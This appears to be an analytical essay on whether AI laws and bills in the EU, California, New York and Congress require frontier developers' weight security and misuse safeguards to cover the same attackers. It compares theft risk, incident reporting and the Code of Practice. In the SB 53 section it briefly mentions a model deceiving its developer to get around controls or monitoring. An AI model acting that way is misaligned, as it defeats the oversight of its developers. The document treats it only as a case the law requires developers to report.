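A bound describes which attackers a developer's evidence covers. The objection also treats it as a standard that a model must meet before release, but a developer can release a model whose bound leaves out top states. For a known weapon, the developer may have a good argument that those states gain little and a low estimate of secondary spread. The claim about novices can then be sound even though those states are outside the bound.

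Deployment also accounts for only part of the theft risk. Suppose a state has an 8% yearly chance of stealing a model that stays inside the company and a 10% chance once three cloud partners hold copies. Cancelling the release would lower the risk by two percentage points. The other eight come from training the model and keeping it, so a developer that applies the bound only to release decisions leaves out most of the risk.

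The objection is correct in some cases. If a model would greatly help a top state cause the harm, the state would plausibly try, and nobody could stop it from stealing the weights, then no developer can truthfully claim that the model is safe from misuse by that state. Leaving the state out of the claim would not change this.

The developer can still argue that the benefits justify the risk, as Anthropic did in February when it said its work passed a cost-benefit test for society. That argument needs separate evidence, including an estimate of the harm from theft. It also raises the question of who should decide, because the developer earns the revenue while other people bear much of the risk. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately determine which safety arguments are good enough.

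## Meeting laws that require both security and misuse mitigation

The law may require a developer of advanced AI to secure its weights and reduce misuse, and the developer often has to describe both efforts in the same document. Neither the European nor the Californian rules explicitly require the two efforts to cover the same attackers. A developer can therefore comply and still have a gap in its misuse argument.

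For each law, it matters what the developer must secure and against whom, what the developer must do about misuse, and whether the two duties concern the same people.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Article 55* requires these providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" from the development, marketing or use of a model, and to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

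Article 55 does not specify which attackers a provider must stop, and it does not define "adequate". The Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it but create no duties themselves, give more detail. The relevant one, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*, extends the protection, where appropriate, to the whole life of the model. It covers theft, leaks, unauthorised access and the circumvention of safety measures, and it mentions securing weights. The drafters therefore saw theft and jailbreaks as related problems, but they did not say how capable a thief the provider has to stop.

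The wording of Article 55 leaves open whether a provider must give a combined bound. The duty to mitigate risk covers "use" of the model and is not limited to customers, so it could include use by a thief who runs a stolen copy. If it does, a provider that addresses only misuse by customers has left out part of the risk. The provider could reply that theft falls under the separate cybersecurity duty, which requires only "adequate" protection.

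### The Code of Practice

Providers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it must show compliance another way until a European standard is available. The Code's Safety and Security chapter has one commitment on security and another on safety mitigations.

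The security commitment is the most useful part for a misuse argument. As ASIS International, an association of security professionals, explains, providers must specify the threat actors that their security is meant to stop. The Code calls this the Security Goal. It must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the provider expects, given what its models can do now and may soon be able to do.

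The Code sets no RAND level, so a provider has some freedom in choosing its goal. For example, the Code does not distinguish between levels of insider threat, so a goal that left out employees with access to the weights, as Anthropic's ASL-3 target does, might fit the wording. The list does not name states, but a company that a state has already tried to hack would struggle to argue that another attempt was unexpected.

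An appendix lists the security measures. According to ASIS International, providers must:

- keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights
- prevent unauthorised copying to devices they do not manage
- protect the weights in transit and in storage
- restrict physical access to data centres and inspect them for unauthorised people or devices.

The appendix also covers outside security reviews and background checks on people who could get access to the weights. A provider can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

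These measures protect "unreleased" weights, meaning weights that the public cannot download. A hosted model's weights therefore stay protected after launch, until the provider publishes or securely deletes them. A model is exempt from all of these measures if an openly downloadable model is more capable. Now that Kimi K3 is free to download, many smaller closed models may qualify. This exemption is too broad for a misuse argument, because a model that is weaker overall could still be better at the one task that a terrorist group needs.

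The safety commitment requires mitigations that hold up under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning. Examples include filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and giving access only to vetted users at first. This commitment has no equivalent of the Security Goal, so a provider has to state which attackers it expects to stop from stealing the weights, but not which it expects to stop from jailbreaking the model. The Code's testing rules partly make up for this by requiring evaluators to match the skill of the people who might realistically misuse the model.

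Both commitments matter when the provider decides whether the remaining systemic risk is acceptable. Under the Code, the sources of that risk include a model's exposure to theft and to the removal of its safeguards. A provider may still leave state attackers out of its Security Goal, but it then has to explain why the risk is acceptable, for example because a state would gain little from the model.

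The provider sends that explanation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, in a report on each model. The report must describe the safety mitigations, the Security Goal and how the security measures meet that goal, so one official can compare the mitigations with the security. Outsiders may see only a summary, and only where publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risk.

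### Who signed, and how the EU enforces the rules

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with Article 55, but it does not have to write a Security Goal if it can satisfy the Commission in another way.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. From that date, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it could request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so an older model may have weaker documentation than its successor until then.

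A provider that signs the Code commits to following a process. A reviewer who wants to use the signature as evidence should ask for the provider's Security Goal and the date of its last report to the AI Office.

### California: SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

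Each of these companies must publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. One is cybersecurity to protect "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Others include setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying mitigations when a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and using third parties to assess whether those mitigations work.

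"Internal or external parties" covers everyone from an intern to a foreign intelligence service. But the law requires a company to describe only how it "approaches" the subject, so it sets no minimum level of security. A company with SL1 security could meet this requirement by describing it accurately. The law sets no minimum for misuse mitigation either, since the company chooses its own thresholds and mitigations. Nothing in the list requires the company to say which attackers its security or its misuse mitigations would stop.

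The word "unreleased" is also less clear in SB 53 than in the European Code. It most naturally describes weights that the company has not published. But elsewhere in SB 53, a model's "release date" is the date it becomes available, and a hosted model becomes available without its weights being published. A company could try to argue that its duty to describe weight security ends at launch. A careful writer would not rely on that reading, because most customers use models that have launched and excluding those models would defeat the purpose of the clause.

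The definition of catastrophic risk comes closer to connecting theft with misuse. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A model can cause such an incident by, for example, giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition does not depend on who receives the help or how they got the model, so it covers the harm if a company stores its weights badly and a terrorist group gets help from a stolen copy.

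Three details of the definition affect how a misuse argument should use it:

- **Free models do not count as a baseline.** The law excludes information that the public can already get in similar form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". A company cannot escape the definition by showing that Kimi K3 gives the same answer.
- **Many cyberattacks fall outside it.** The definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A hacker who closely directs a stolen model would probably not meet that condition.
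- **Lawful federal activity is excluded.** If the US government lawfully took or used the weights, the resulting risk would not count, so the law gives a company no reason to include its own government among its attackers.

Contractor platforms are another weak point. Under SB 53, a company does not "deploy" a model when it makes the model available to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. Contractors' access therefore may not trigger the duty to publish a transparency report with each new model, even where the classifiers are off. The law still covers the risk from that access, because its definition of risk includes development.

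### When California requires a company to report a theft

Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". An analysis for the California Assembly describes the same category. A company must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

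Suppose a state steals a model's weights in March, and the company finds out in April. Nobody has been hurt, so the company doesn't have to report the theft under this clause. The theft qualifies as an incident only in November, when a small group uses a leaked copy to injure someone. On a literal reading, the 24-hour rule would not have applied in April either, because it covers only events that already qualify as incidents.

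SB 53 is stricter about deceptive models than about stolen weights. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer has to report it even if nobody was hurt. The developer might not have to report a theft of all the model's weights that injured nobody.

The injury condition limits what anyone can infer from a company's silence. Take the earlier example of a 10% prior chance of theft and a company that notices half of all thefts. Suppose one theft in ten leads to an injury that year, and the company reports only what the law requires. Then only 5% of thefts produce a report, and the chance of theft given no report is:

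0.10 × 0.95 ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90) = 9.5%

The absence of a report has lowered the estimate by half a percentage point. If the developer had to report every theft it noticed, the estimate would be the 5.3% calculated earlier.

That is roughly the position of the EU's AI Office. Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights, within five days, even if no one has been injured. But the public learns little from either system. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 its emergency office will publish only anonymised totals.

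### New York: the RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and the amendments that made it final on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments align the Act with California's law, after Hochul objected that the original was not specific enough.

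The law firm Davis Polk explains that the largest developers will have to publish a framework and follow it. Because New York copied much of California's law, the framework will probably have to describe weight security and misuse mitigation as separate subjects, as it does in California. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from another law firm, warns that some provisions differ markedly from California's. A developer should compare the two laws before using one framework for both states.

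The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had tied the two duties more closely. It called for cybersecurity protections to reduce the risk of both unauthorised access and misuse, "including by sophisticated actors". That wording would have been hard to satisfy with security that protected only against criminals, though it did not require the same list of attackers for both duties.

Developers also need to check the Act's reporting rules. When Hochul first signed it, CIO Dive reported a deadline of 72 hours after a developer learns of an incident, far shorter than California's 15 days. The deadline applies only if the event counts as an incident. The 2025 bill's definition included thefts of weights that showed an increased risk of critical harm, whereas California's includes thefts only once they result in death or injury. A developer that uses California's definition for both states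 could miss a New York deadline by months if New York's final definition is broader.

New York's Department of Financial Services will make detailed rules and enforce the Act. It could fix the gap without a new law by using those rules to ask developers which attackers their frameworks cover.

### Bills before Congress, none of them law

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI as of December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a company would still have to meet California's and New York's requirements.

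**FRONTIER Act.** The July 2026 version of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles SB 53 but treats weights differently. Large developers would have to publish how they secure "nonpublic model weights", a term that clearly includes a hosted model's weights. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt. The July version also adds help with cyber weapons to the definition of catastrophic risk, so it would cover some human-directed attacks that SB 53 leaves out.

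The July version has two kinds of outside check. A yearly audit would check whether a large developer follows its own framework. For the very largest developers, a licensed independent verification organisation would also judge whether the framework and the mitigations are adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor could not make that comparison properly without estimating the harm from theft, but the July text does not require a list of attackers.

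Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and her former co-sponsor Jay Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim and colleagues describe the revision as the least prescriptive of the three bills and say it sets no binding federal safety standards. The clauses on weights may also have changed, so a writer should cite the July version by date.

Sen. Adam Schiff announced the **MONITOR Act** on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues describe no duty in the bill to secure weights. Approval at release would also come too late to prevent a theft during development.

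Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the **SAFE AI Act** on 19 November and have since produced a discussion draft. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model, but does not mention weight security. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally, which is early enough to assess who could steal the models.

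The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This probably would not cover a stolen copy, because if a thief tells the model to attack a hospital and it does, the thief intended that action. Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it became law.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who sees both the safeguards and the security could compare them without waiting for Congress.

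### The laws and bills compared

| Law or bill | What must be secured | Against whom | Misuse mitigation | Must the attackers match? | Is a theft without injury reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Model and physical infrastructure | Not specified | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Not stated | Only if it counts as a "serious incident" |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Weights until published or deleted, with an exemption for weaker models | Attackers named in the Security Goal | Mitigations that withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning | No, but both affect whether the risk is acceptable | Yes, within five days |
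| California, SB 53 (in force) | "Unreleased" weights | "Internal or external parties" | Describe and apply mitigations for catastrophic risk | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Probably similar to California | Probably similar to California | Publish and follow a risk framework | Probably not | Depends on the final definition |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (not law) | "Nonpublic" weights | Not specified | Framework, plus an outside judgement for the largest developers | No | Yes |
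| MONITOR Act (not law) | No duty described by Hashim and colleagues | Not described | Approval before release | Not described | Not described |
| SAFE AI Act (not law) | No duty in the sponsors' announcement | Not described | Government standards and testing | Not described | Not described |

### One framework under each law

Suppose an imaginary company publishes a framework with these two sentences:

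> We protect the weights of all our models at SL3. Our safeguards prevent all users of Model X from getting significant help with biological weapons.

The company has signed the European Code, has customers in California and New York, and is large enough to meet every threshold. If both sentences are true, a state-backed team would get no useful help through an account but could still steal the weights, because SL3 is not meant to stop such a team.

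The mismatch is most likely to be exposed under the Code. The Code requires the company to name the attackers that "SL3" is meant to stop, so it would list criminal groups and insiders. An official at the AI Office could then ask what happens when a state-backed team steals Model X, and why the resulting risk is acceptable. The company might have a good answer. If it had not signed the Code, the Commission could ask the same questions under Article 55, but the company would not have to identify the two groups of attackers in writing first.

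The framework would probably meet California's law because it describes weight security and mitigations, and the company follows it. It would probably meet New York's too, unless the Department of Financial Services writes rules that go further.

One provision of California's SB 53 could apply to the company, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The company's lawyers could defend the second sentence, because someone running a stolen copy is arguably not a "user" of its service. They would have more trouble if the chief executive told reporters that nobody could use Model X to make a biological weapon. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but an internal document that lists states among the likely thieves would make that defence hard to sustain.

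Under the July version of FRONTIER, the yearly audit would find nothing wrong, because the company follows its framework. The separate judgement of adequacy could reveal the mismatch if the assessor considered theft by states. The outcome under MONITOR or SAFE would depend on what the testers or the government's standards covered.

All of these laws would allow the company to add a third sentence: "We do not claim to stop state-backed teams from stealing the weights and using them without these safeguards." SB 53 lets a developer redact details that would endanger its cybersecurity if it describes what kind of information it removed and why. The third sentence would hardly qualify for redaction, because a state capable of stealing the weights learns little from being told that SL3 was not built to stop it.
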